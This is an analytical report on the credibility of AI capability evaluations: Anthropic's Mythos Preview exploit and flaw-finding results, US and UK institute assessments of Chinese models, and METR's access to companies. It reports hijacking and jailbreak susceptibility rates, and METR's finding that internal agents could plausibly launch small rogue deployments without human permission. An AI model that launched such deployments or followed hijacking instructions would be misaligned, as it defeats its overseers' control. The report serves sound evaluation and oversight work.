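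The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but did not know whether it could attack well-defended ones. The result may also understate the model's ability, because its performance was still improving when it reached the computing limit.

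By the end of April, the institute had run OpenAI's GPT-5.5 through the same simulation, and the model completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that both models averaged around 22 steps. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected.

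Ten attempts per model can't show which is better. If the two models were equally good and had five successes between them, Mythos Preview would get at least three of the five half the time. A result of 3 successes in 10 attempts is compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%.

People were also comparing different versions of the model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the most thorough outside review, found that some of the early tests had used an early version of Mythos Preview that really was close to GPT-5.5. Glasswing participants had a much stronger version. In the UK institute's tests, this stronger version completed a second simulation, an attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No other model had completed it.

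Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a single index, similar to the general index METR used to measure Anthropic's pace, and compared each model with the linear trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview, announced in April, scored about what the trend predicted for November, which put it about seven months ahead, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

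The index mostly measures exploit development, and two new academic benchmarks contributed much of the jump. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes both. ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in a browser component. Mythos Preview turned 21 of them into full control of the component. No other model did this with the same tools, though one did it twice with proprietary tools. ExploitGym contains 898 known flaws, and the model gets two hours for each, with some defences switched off. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 in 15.

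These benchmarks are only partly independent of Anthropic, which supported their development and ran the Mythos Preview trials. However, the ExploitBench researchers checked Anthropic's results and transcripts, and a program does the scoring, so there was little room for generous grading. The UK institute's results, on tasks Anthropic was not involved in, support the same conclusion.

Discovery is harder to judge. Epoch AI could find no public benchmark that was still difficult enough for the best models, so it counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. This increase is weaker evidence than it looks, because spending on the search rose at the same time. With $100 million in credits, people might have found many of the same flaws using an older model. Anthropic's own researchers had written that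 Opus 4.6 found serious flaws "almost everywhere we looked".

Reports from users are mixed. Anthropic reported in its May 2026 *Project Glasswing* update that Mozilla found 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. A fair comparison would need the same code and budget for both models. Curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, is a tougher test because people and AI tools had already searched its code heavily. Mythos Preview reported five flaws in curl, of which one was real and of low severity. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools.

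Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models had been too. Its advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered.

### Other models on the same flaws

Stanislav Fort's company, AISLE, sells a rival system for finding software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave the relevant code to small, cheap models that anyone can download or rent. All eight models found one of the flaws. On a subtler, 27-year-old flaw, one small model reconstructed the whole problem, but most of the others missed important parts of it and one labelled the code secure. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* found that sceptics, including the security expert Bruce Schneier, cited this work widely.

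Fort gave the models a great deal of help by picking out the faulty function and explaining how the program used it and where its data came from. Mythos Preview had started with whole software projects and a general request to find a vulnerability. In the discussion under *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, a commenter compares Fort's test to looking for a needle among two pieces of straw. Fort replies in effect that a good system can narrow the search before it consults a model, and says the tests don't show small models finding and exploiting such flaws on their own.

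A reader then pointed out that one of the models still reported a flaw in the fixed code. Fort ran six models three times each on both versions. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code, but also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the fixed code. If one function in a thousand contained a flaw, a model with those error rates would flag about 667 of the thousand, and only one of those would be faulty. Correctly flagging a faulty function is therefore weak evidence that a model can search a large program.

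In a separate test by the security firm Vidoc, Opus 4.6 reproduced the 27-year-old flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. So at least one older model could recognise one of Anthropic's best examples, although recognising a published flaw is easier than finding it first.

New flaws allow a better comparison because nobody can supply hints. In another post, *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort counted three published flaws each for AISLE and Anthropic in the same release cycle of FreeBSD, an operating system Anthropic had used as a showcase. This suggests that a specialist team can find new flaws without Mythos Preview. But the counts are small, Fort chose the comparison, and the two companies may have spent very different amounts.

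### What happened to the reported flaws

Anthropic now publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. The figures below, from Anthropic's public dashboard (2026), are for 2 November and include findings by other Claude models.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
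| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has followed the programme since April. That month, CSO Online's *Behind the Mythos hype, Glasswing has just one confirmed CVE* (2026) reported that VulnCheck could tie only one publicly registered flaw to the programme. By November, Garrity had counted 442 registered flaws credited to Anthropic, but was still unimpressed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) points out that this is about 0.5% of all flaws registered that year. It also reports 217 fixes, which is far fewer than the dashboard shows and only 15 more than in September.

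*Glasswing* (2026), from the German news site KIberblick, compares the two sets of figures. It attributes the difference to VulnCheck counting only entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed ledger, while the 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch. The choice of denominator matters even more. Garrity divides the 217 by all 37,966 candidates and gets 0.6%. Dividing 629 by the 5,087 that maintainers have received gives 12%. Neither figure includes flaws that Glasswing's partners fixed in their own products, which outsiders can't count.

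Garrity also misreads a jump in duplicates, from 2 to about 1,670, as a sign that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic withholds them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. The jump therefore shows that Anthropic had overcounted, which is a fair but different criticism. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, so like Fort, it has a commercial interest in the argument.

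The number of fixes is a poor measure of the model's ability because it depends heavily on how much time maintainers have. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down. The share of findings that proved real and their severity are more useful measures.

Outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed. The rate may be lower for the rest, because the firms had reviewed only 17% of the candidates and Anthropic sent them the most serious-looking ones first. The 94% also includes real flaws that someone had already reported or that maintainers don't intend to fix. More than 3,200 reports went to maintainers without this outside review, some at the maintainers' request. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Stenberg received 45 reports about curl and worked through 34. Of those 34, nineteen were not vulnerabilities, six were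 real but of low severity, and VulnCheck lists the other nine as awaiting assessment.

The severity ratings were less accurate. By May, outside firms or, in a few cases, Anthropic had checked 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 as real but only 1,094, or 62% of those checked, as high or critical. That is well below April's 89% agreement, although the two figures measure different things. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers had rated 51.3% that way.

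Help Net Security found the same tendency in 27 registered flaws. The model's rating differed from the later one in 14 cases and was too high in 13 of them. The model had rated seven of those 13 flaws critical, the highest rating, so any error in those seven had to be an overestimate. In the other seven cases, six ratings were too high and one was too low. This is weaker evidence, but it is consistent with Garrity's larger comparison. It also counts against Epoch AI's view in June that the model was good at judging severity, though older models may have been worse.

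### Which parts of the warning held up

Anthropic was right about exploit development. Mythos Preview was far better than Opus 4.6 on tests built by several groups, and better than GPT-5.5 once people tested the right version. The size of the lead is less certain (Epoch AI's interval is 3 to 13 months), and nobody has published a test against a well-defended network.

The claim of thousands of serious flaws was roughly right, but Anthropic overstated how confident it could be, since in April it had extrapolated from only 198 reports. By May, the model had rated 6,202 open-source findings high or critical. If 62% of them deserve that rating, nearly 3,900 are serious. That assumes the unreviewed findings are as good as the reviewed ones, which they may not be. There is still no good evidence of a leap in the ability to find flaws, as opposed to a large increase in searching by models that were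 already good at it.

Most of the errors outsiders found made the model look more dangerous, as one would expect if Anthropic's commercial interest had affected the announcement. But the model produced the inflated ratings, and Anthropic published the corrected 62%, along with the data Garrity used to criticise it. A company interested only in publicity would have had little reason to publish either.

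It is much harder to say whether the danger was as great as Anthropic suggested. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 registered flaws, and took this as evidence against the warning. But attackers would leave most of these flaws alone whether the flaws were minor or defenders had fixed them in time. The restriction may also have prevented some attacks. Anthropic could have made its warning easier to score by stating in April what share of its findings it expected maintainers to confirm at each level of severity, and how soon it expected attackers to have a comparable model.

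## Government institutes and the US reports on Chinese models

Critics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating because it sells the model it was warning about. The worry about a government institute is that it will favour its own country's companies. The United States has published several evaluations of Chinese models since September 2025, and other groups have measured many of the same models.

### Who the institutes answer to

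The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST, and it has since become CAISSI. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models and to assess the capabilities of US and "adversary" AI systems. It describes itself as a key part of efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". It is also the AI industry's main point of contact in the US government, so it works with American companies while evaluating their Chinese rivals.

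The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government's technology department and is also publicly funded. Both institutes generally need a developer's consent to test a closed model, because it runs only on servers the developer controls.

Government institutes don't need the developer's consent to test an open-weight model, because anyone can download it. CAISI downloaded the Chinese model for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) from a public website and ran it on its own cloud servers. To test the American models' abilities, it used versions with some safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't get. Anthropic or OpenAI could refuse to provide such versions in future after an unwelcome finding, whereas Z.ai has no access to withdraw. CAISI therefore has a practical reason to go easier on American companies, apart from any wish to promote them.

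### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek: R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. Only the tests of hacking skill clearly concerned a dangerous capability. Other tests covered price, censorship and how easily an attacker could misuse or redirect a model.

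The best American model beat V3.1, which CAISI rated as DeepSeek's best, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. CAISI also tested AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than those running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. When testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's refusals, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

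Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind," and that this weakness showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI had tested models from only one Chinese company, so its results couldn't support a conclusion about foreign AI in general. CAISI's own summary also overstated some findings. It said DeepSeek's models cost more than comparable American ones, but its evidence was that one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1. It also gave the 12-fold ratio without the underlying rates, although 12% against 1% would be a much smaller problem than 96% against 8%.

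Epoch AI, which has no duty to promote American industry, has scored all seven models on its general capability index.

| Model | Epoch AI's score | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | Fixed reference point |
| GPT-5-mini | 144.2 | 141.5 to 146.4 |
| Opus 4 | 143.1 | 140.0 to 145.2 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 141.8 | 139.0 to 143.8 |
| gpt-oss (larger version) | 139.6 | 135.2 to 143.1 |
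| DeepSeek R1 | 139.3 | 136.9 to 141.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 138.5 | 135.1 to 143.0 |

These scores support CAISI's main measurement. GPT-5 was about 8 points ahead of the best DeepSeek model, roughly the same as GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5 the following spring. The scores don't support Lutnick's description, because the other three American models scored close to R1-0528, one of them slightly below it. The index doesn't cover jailbreaks or hijacking, so it can't confirm or contradict those findings.

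### How CAISI arrived at eight months

In November 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model yet. DeepSeek V4 Pro replaced it the following April. DeepSeek reported that V4 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI (2026) concluded on 1 May that V4 was closer to GPT-5, and so about eight months behind.

To combine results from different benchmarks, CAISI used a method from exam marking called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task:

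chance of success = σ(model's ability − task's difficulty)

The function σ converts the difference into a probability, which is 50% when ability and difficulty are equal. On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points of ability triples the odds of success. V4 scored 800, and GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. On a task that V4 had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

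Most of this gap came from three of the nine benchmarks. V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by 39 percentage points on hacking exercises, by 34 on PortBench, which involves rewriting software in another programming language, and by 33 on abstract puzzles. It trailed by at most 7 points on the other six, which covered mathematics, science and a second kind of software task. CAISI gave equal weight to five subject areas and to each benchmark within an area. If the same weights are applied to the nine benchmarks V4 took, the three where it did worst get half of the total weight.

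An evaluator that wanted V4 to look weak might well have chosen those three, but they are also better at separating strong models. Every model scored at least 90% on the mathematics tests, so even a large difference in ability would barely show there. Two of the three, PortBench and the puzzles, also use tasks that aren't public, so models are less likely to have seen the answers in training. But this also means outsiders can't check whether PortBench is fair to both sides.

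The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* argued that CAISI probably had a political agenda. CAISI's chart seemed to show the gap between American and Chinese models widening, whereas an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis showed it holding roughly steady. CAISI wrote only that the American lead tended to be about eight months. If Chinese models stay eight months behind, the gap in scores will grow whenever American progress speeds up, so the two charts may conflict less than they appear to.

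CAISI's best defence is that it explained its method and showed where it disagreed with DeepSeek. It ran V4 with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced one of the company's published scores, which makes a faulty set-up less likely. It also wrote that it had committed to its benchmarks beforehand and hadn't chosen them by result. This is weaker than preregistration, because CAISI made the statement alongside the results and cited no earlier public plan. An advance commitment also wouldn't prevent all bias, because CAISI already knew from 2025 that DeepSeek's models were furthest behind in software engineering and hacking, and could have predicted which tests would widen the gap.

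CAISI did publish one result unfavorable to American companies. It found that DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI listed this among its key findings, seven months after announcing that DeepSeek's models cost more.

### How large others think the gap is

Epoch AI found in an earlier analysis that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. CAISI's estimate for V4 is close to that average.

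Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones for January to May 2026. This is nearly the same comparison, since leading open models such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 were Chinese. Epoch estimated a lag of four months under a generous rule that counted an open model as having caught up unless the closed one was significantly better. The lag was six months if the open model's estimated score had to be higher than the closed model's. Epoch tracked the best open model available each day, which may not have been V4. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored V4 at 52 at release, just behind Kimi K2.6 at 54.

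The estimated lag of a Chinese model behind American ones depends as much on the starting date as on the scores. On Epoch's index, Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, falls between GPT-5, from August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November. Its lag is eight months if counted from GPT-5, which it had overtaken, or five months if counted from Gemini 3 Pro, which it had yet to match. CAISI counted from GPT-5 because V4 performed about as well, which is reasonable but tends to give a longer lag.

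The choice of benchmarks can matter even more. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (July 2026), the commentator scaling01 calculated that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the US frontier on Artificial Analysis's index but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary version of Epoch's. The first index gives 58% of its weight to AI agents and short coding problems, where Kimi K3 did well. Some estimates don't use months. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), but this percentage can't be converted into a delay.

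UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured only hacking ability. The table shows its results beside the others.

| Source of the estimate | Model | Basis | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks it selected | About 2 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Separate hacking tasks | 5 months |
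| Epoch AI | Best open models, January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 or 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Separate hacking tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 months |

CAISI's estimate of the gap for V4 is the longest in the table, which is consistent with wanting the rival to look weak, but it is only about two months longer than Epoch's stricter estimate. The choice of model, benchmarks and starting date could easily explain that difference. The GLM-5.2 results show no sign that CAISI exaggerated the gap. CAISI and the UK institute, using separate tasks, both put the model's hacking ability level with Opus 4.6. On the simulated network, the UK institute rated GLM-5.2 lower than CAISI did.

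A short lag can also serve political interests. In August 2026, Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, wrote to the Commerce Department that CAISI could not be without a leader at such a critical moment in Chinese AI development. A finding that a Chinese model is strong supports requests for more staff and money, while a finding that it is weak supports buying American. Since either result would please someone in Washington, critics who allege bias should predict its direction before seeing the results. They usually claim that CAISI will understate Chinese models' abilities, but its 2026 results give that claim little support.

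### Fair and unfair comparisons in the GLM-5.2 report

CAISI's tone had changed a good deal by July 2026, when it published its assessment of GLM-5.2. It called the model probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and described its safeguards and security as "mixed". None of the publicly available hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2, and CAISI judged it probably more resistant to such attacks than other open models. CAISI put this apparent resistance in the opening summary, though an office determined to make Chinese models look unsafe could have given it less prominence.

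CAISI also helped GLM-5.2 by using a special prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, because scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. CAISI ran a compressed version of the model, but this seems to be the version Z.ai offers to users, and CAISI checked that it could reproduce some of the company's published scores.

The safeguards comparison was less even. CAISI tested the American models as their developers offer them to the public, including any separate filters that block dangerous requests. It ran GLM-5.2 on CAISI's own servers, without any protections that Z.ai might add to its service. CAISI acknowledged that testing through Z.ai's service might have given different results.

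The comparison is fair for measuring the risk of misuse, because someone who wants to misuse GLM-5.2 can download it and avoid Z.ai's filters. But a company that uses Z.ai's online service may be better protected than the results suggest.

GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused the ten exploit-development tasks, which did not state a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. The biology test measured whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether its answers were correct, so it provides evidence about GLM-5.2's safeguards but little evidence about how much the model could help someone cause harm.

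### What the UK institute publishes

The UK institute describes itself as independent, but it relies on the goodwill of the companies whose closed models it tests, whereas it can test downloadable Chinese models without their developers' goodwill. The closed-model companies might welcome a finding that open-weight models are weak, which would make paying for a closed model more attractive, or that they are dangerous, which might lead to restrictions on competitors.

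UK AISI acknowledged that it had probably slightly underestimated the open models because it had made no special effort to draw out their best performance. That error would make the gap between open and closed models look larger, which would favour the closed-model companies. But the institute disclosed the error, and its main conclusion was that the gap had narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months.

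Outsiders can't fully check whether the gap has narrowed. The institute published the number of tasks, their difficulty levels, the attempts allowed and the computing limits, but the 2025 figure comes from internal tests whose detailed results it hasn't released. It also applied the range of 4 to 7 months to both GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, although V4 lagged by more than seven months on the simulated company network. V4 did worse on that test than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and was not among the best models for hacking even then. Leaving this result out of the headline range made the gap look narrower.

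The institute did warn that the network results were weaker evidence because there were fewer networks than separate tasks, and that a model might get stuck because it couldn't hack the next machine or because it couldn't keep track of a long plan. These caveats make the summary look more like a simplification than an attempt to alarm people. Still, a reader who saw only the headline would think V4 was closer to the leading models than the full set of tests showed.

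### When several teams test the same model

The US and UK institutes also test models together. They jointly tested a model before its release when the American institute was still called the AI Safety Institute, and both belong to an international network that, according to NIST, has published key practices for evaluation. They released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) in July, a week after Moonshot announced the model.

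On ExploitBench, the benchmark of known browser flaws, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker likes, while the best models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On the UK institute's simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts. Opus 4.6, released five months before Kimi K3, had averaged 16 steps in the UK institute's earlier tests. That suggests a lag of about five months on this test, close to scaling01's estimate from Epoch's general index.

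The two institutes called these results preliminary. They had run only a few tests, and Kimi K3's overall hacking score came from ExploitBench alone. As in CAISI's other reports, they had switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so they were comparing Kimi K3 with abilities that ordinary customers couldn't fully use.

A joint report gives each team a chance to catch the other's mistakes and object to slanted wording. But it usually contains a single set of results, so readers can't tell whether one team alone would have reached a different answer. Separate tests of the same models are more useful for finding bias. One can compare how far apart the two teams put an American and a Chinese model:

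difference between teams = (American score − Chinese score, from team A) − (American score − Chinese score, from team B)

Suppose CAISI gives an American model 70 and a Chinese one 50, while another team gives them 60 and 45 (these numbers are invented). CAISI's higher scores for both models may only mean that its tests are easier. But its gap between the models is 20 points and the other team's is 15, so CAISI's results favour the American model by 5 points relative to the other team's. A different mix of tasks could explain this difference, which would have to recur across many models to suggest a national preference.

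Small changes in set-up can produce differences of this size. In its own report, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points. The joint report two weeks later gave 24% for the same model and benchmark, without explaining the change. The difference is about a third of the gap between GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. National interest is not an obvious explanation, since CAISI took part in both reports, but a critic might well suspect bias if an American and a Chinese team differed by the same amount.

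The comparison also misses any bias both teams share. The American and British institutes work closely together, and both need access to the same American companies' closed models, so their agreement about GLM-5.2 is less reassuring than agreement between teams with opposing interests would be. Private testers can help a little. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed 3 at least once. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. A Chinese institute's evaluation of American and Chinese models, using tasks both sides had accepted beforehand, would be a much harder test of the American results.

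## METR and the evaluator's need for access

The American and British institutes can at least test open-weight models without asking anyone. METR, the nonprofit that measured Anthropic's research speed, mostly studies things it can see only if a company gives it access, such as unreleased models and the systems that monitor them. It sells no model and takes no money from AI companies, so it lacks the most obvious reasons to favour them. But it needs their permission to do this work, and it needs donors, who presumably give because they think AI may be dangerous.

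### What METR lives on

METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, and became independent in December 2023. Its list of announcements, *Updates*, records about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, so the commitments come to roughly $2 million per employee, though the money may have to last several years and METR is hiring.

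METR accepts free tokens from AI companies, which let it use their models without paying. For the study of research speed, METR used Anthropic's tokens mostly to analyse data, according to Bot Mutiny. Tokens are the main thing AI companies sell, so taking them is much like taking money. METR could probably afford to buy its own tokens if a company stopped supplying them, but it couldn't buy access to unreleased models or private data.

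Investigations also use a lot of staff time. The study of research speed took about 28 person-weeks, so a team of six doing nothing else could complete about ten such studies a year. A company that withdrew near the end could waste months of work, which gives METR a practical reason to avoid quarrels with companies even when its income is secure.

### The terms of the Frontier Risk Report

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the AI agents they use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concludes that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but couldn't have made them hard to shut down. METR expected that to change substantially within months.

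Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which non-public information METR could disclose. The companies received a draft of the public report a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments, but they had no right to approve the report. These terms gave METR more freedom than some of its earlier agreements, which had required it to submit reports for approval.

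The companies still had a good deal of control. Until a company approved the release of its information, it could leave the study without METR telling anyone. It could also redact or anonymise private information. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, which it acknowledged was a subjective judgement, so some interesting supporting details were left out without a note.

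METR also admitted that its need for good working relationships had affected the study. This was one reason it offered the silent exit. It also set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. It sometimes dropped unflattering points because it couldn't fully defend them and they mattered little to its main conclusions.

That is a good reason to cut a sentence, but a bias could still arise if METR kept flattering claims that were no better supported than the ones it cut, just as an evaluator can bias a score by looking for only one kind of error. One reader commented under the summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR stands by its conclusions, and nobody has published a comparison of the claims it kept with those it cut.

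In its *Progress Report* (2026) for donors, METR calls the study the "most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development to date". The *Progress Report* gives both the worrying and the reassuring findings, but doesn't mention the silent exit or the omitted claims. Donors could follow a link to the full report, and charities usually present their work favourably. Still, METR has reason both to keep companies comfortable and to make its work sound important to donors.

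### How a silent exit can bias a true report

Suppose five companies join a study of how well they monitor their AI agents, and their systems catch 90%, 85%, 80%, 75% and 40% of harmful actions, an average of 74%. The fifth company reads its private report and withdraws. The evaluator then accurately reports that the participating companies' systems caught 82.5% on average, but a reader who takes this figure to describe the industry will be too optimistic.

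If the evaluator had announced that one of five companies had left, readers could have calculated that the average for all five was between 66% and 86%, because the missing company's figure must be between 0% and 100%. If the exit isn't announced, readers can't calculate this range because they don't know whether a company is missing.

METR's procedure allowed a company to read the findings about itself before deciding whether to stay, so companies with bad results would have the most reason to leave. A company might also leave for reasons unrelated to its results, such as a shortage of staff, and its departure then need not raise or lower the average.

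A company's silent exit could weaken METR's reassuring conclusion more than its worrying one. If agents at one participating company could start a small rogue deployment, that remains true whatever happened elsewhere. But the finding that agents couldn't make such a deployment hard to shut down may not hold at the company that left.

There is no evidence that a fifth company left. Even if none did, the option to leave gave each participant leverage, since METR could lose the company's information by pressing too hard over a redaction. But some of the four might have refused to join without that option, leaving METR with less to report.

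### Employee-like access at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced closer access for METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Anthropic therefore wants outside evaluators to see the private evidence and publish reasoned conclusions.

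Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and a place to work. They can use nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

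METR published another review five days later under older and much stricter terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed whether Anthropic's models might cause serious harm by pursuing aims the company didn't intend. They worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report and called their review relatively lightweight.

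| METR's work | What METR could see | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | Internal models and private information from four companies | Leave silently or redact private information, but not veto the report |
| Misalignment review of October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto the review or redact any part of it |
| Employee-like access from October 2026 | Many of Anthropic's internal tools and systems | Require some redactions, but not veto the risk analysis |

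Anthropic made no redactions to the misalignment review, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions after receiving its comments. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". So a published review can be harsh even when the company could have vetoed it. But published reviews are a poor sample, because any that a company vetoed would be missing.

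Closer access helps METR find things that Anthropic left out of a report or didn't notice. But evaluators then work every day beside the people whose judgements they are checking. Closer access also doesn't guarantee that outsiders learn more, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's study of research speed showed.

Anthropic writes that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial condition fairly well, but the operational one is harder to meet because the six employees use Anthropic's equipment, offices and internal systems. Anthropic's arrangement with the consultancy Accenture is further from this ideal. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although Anthropic argues that the money should come from a common pool or from governments.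 Accenture is also a major customer for Anthropic's coding tool. No common standards yet determine what such embedded evaluators may see or must report.

### The case against METR's independence

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes unequivocally that it is not. Bank supervisors have legal authority and can't be sent away by the bank, whereas METR has only the powers that Anthropic gives it and can take back.

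Gyges' first objection is that METR and Anthropic are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accounting rules would probably bar METR from auditing Anthropic. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest, and a similar history between the two firms' managers would also be a concern. METR could reduce this problem by choosing staff without such ties, but in a small organisation they may still answer to managers who have them.

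The second objection is that there are too few evaluators. Only some of METR's 35 or so employees evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands of people. Six embedded evaluators can't follow everything that happens there. They can still investigate selected questions, as METR did with research speed, but that is a much narrower job than supervising a bank.

Gyges also examines METR's funding. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest source of charitable funding for work on AI, and its main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient funded the Alignment Research Center when METR was still part of that organisation. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. METR seems to have mostly ended its direct financial tie to Coefficient, but it received $10 million from a programme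 that Coefficient had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

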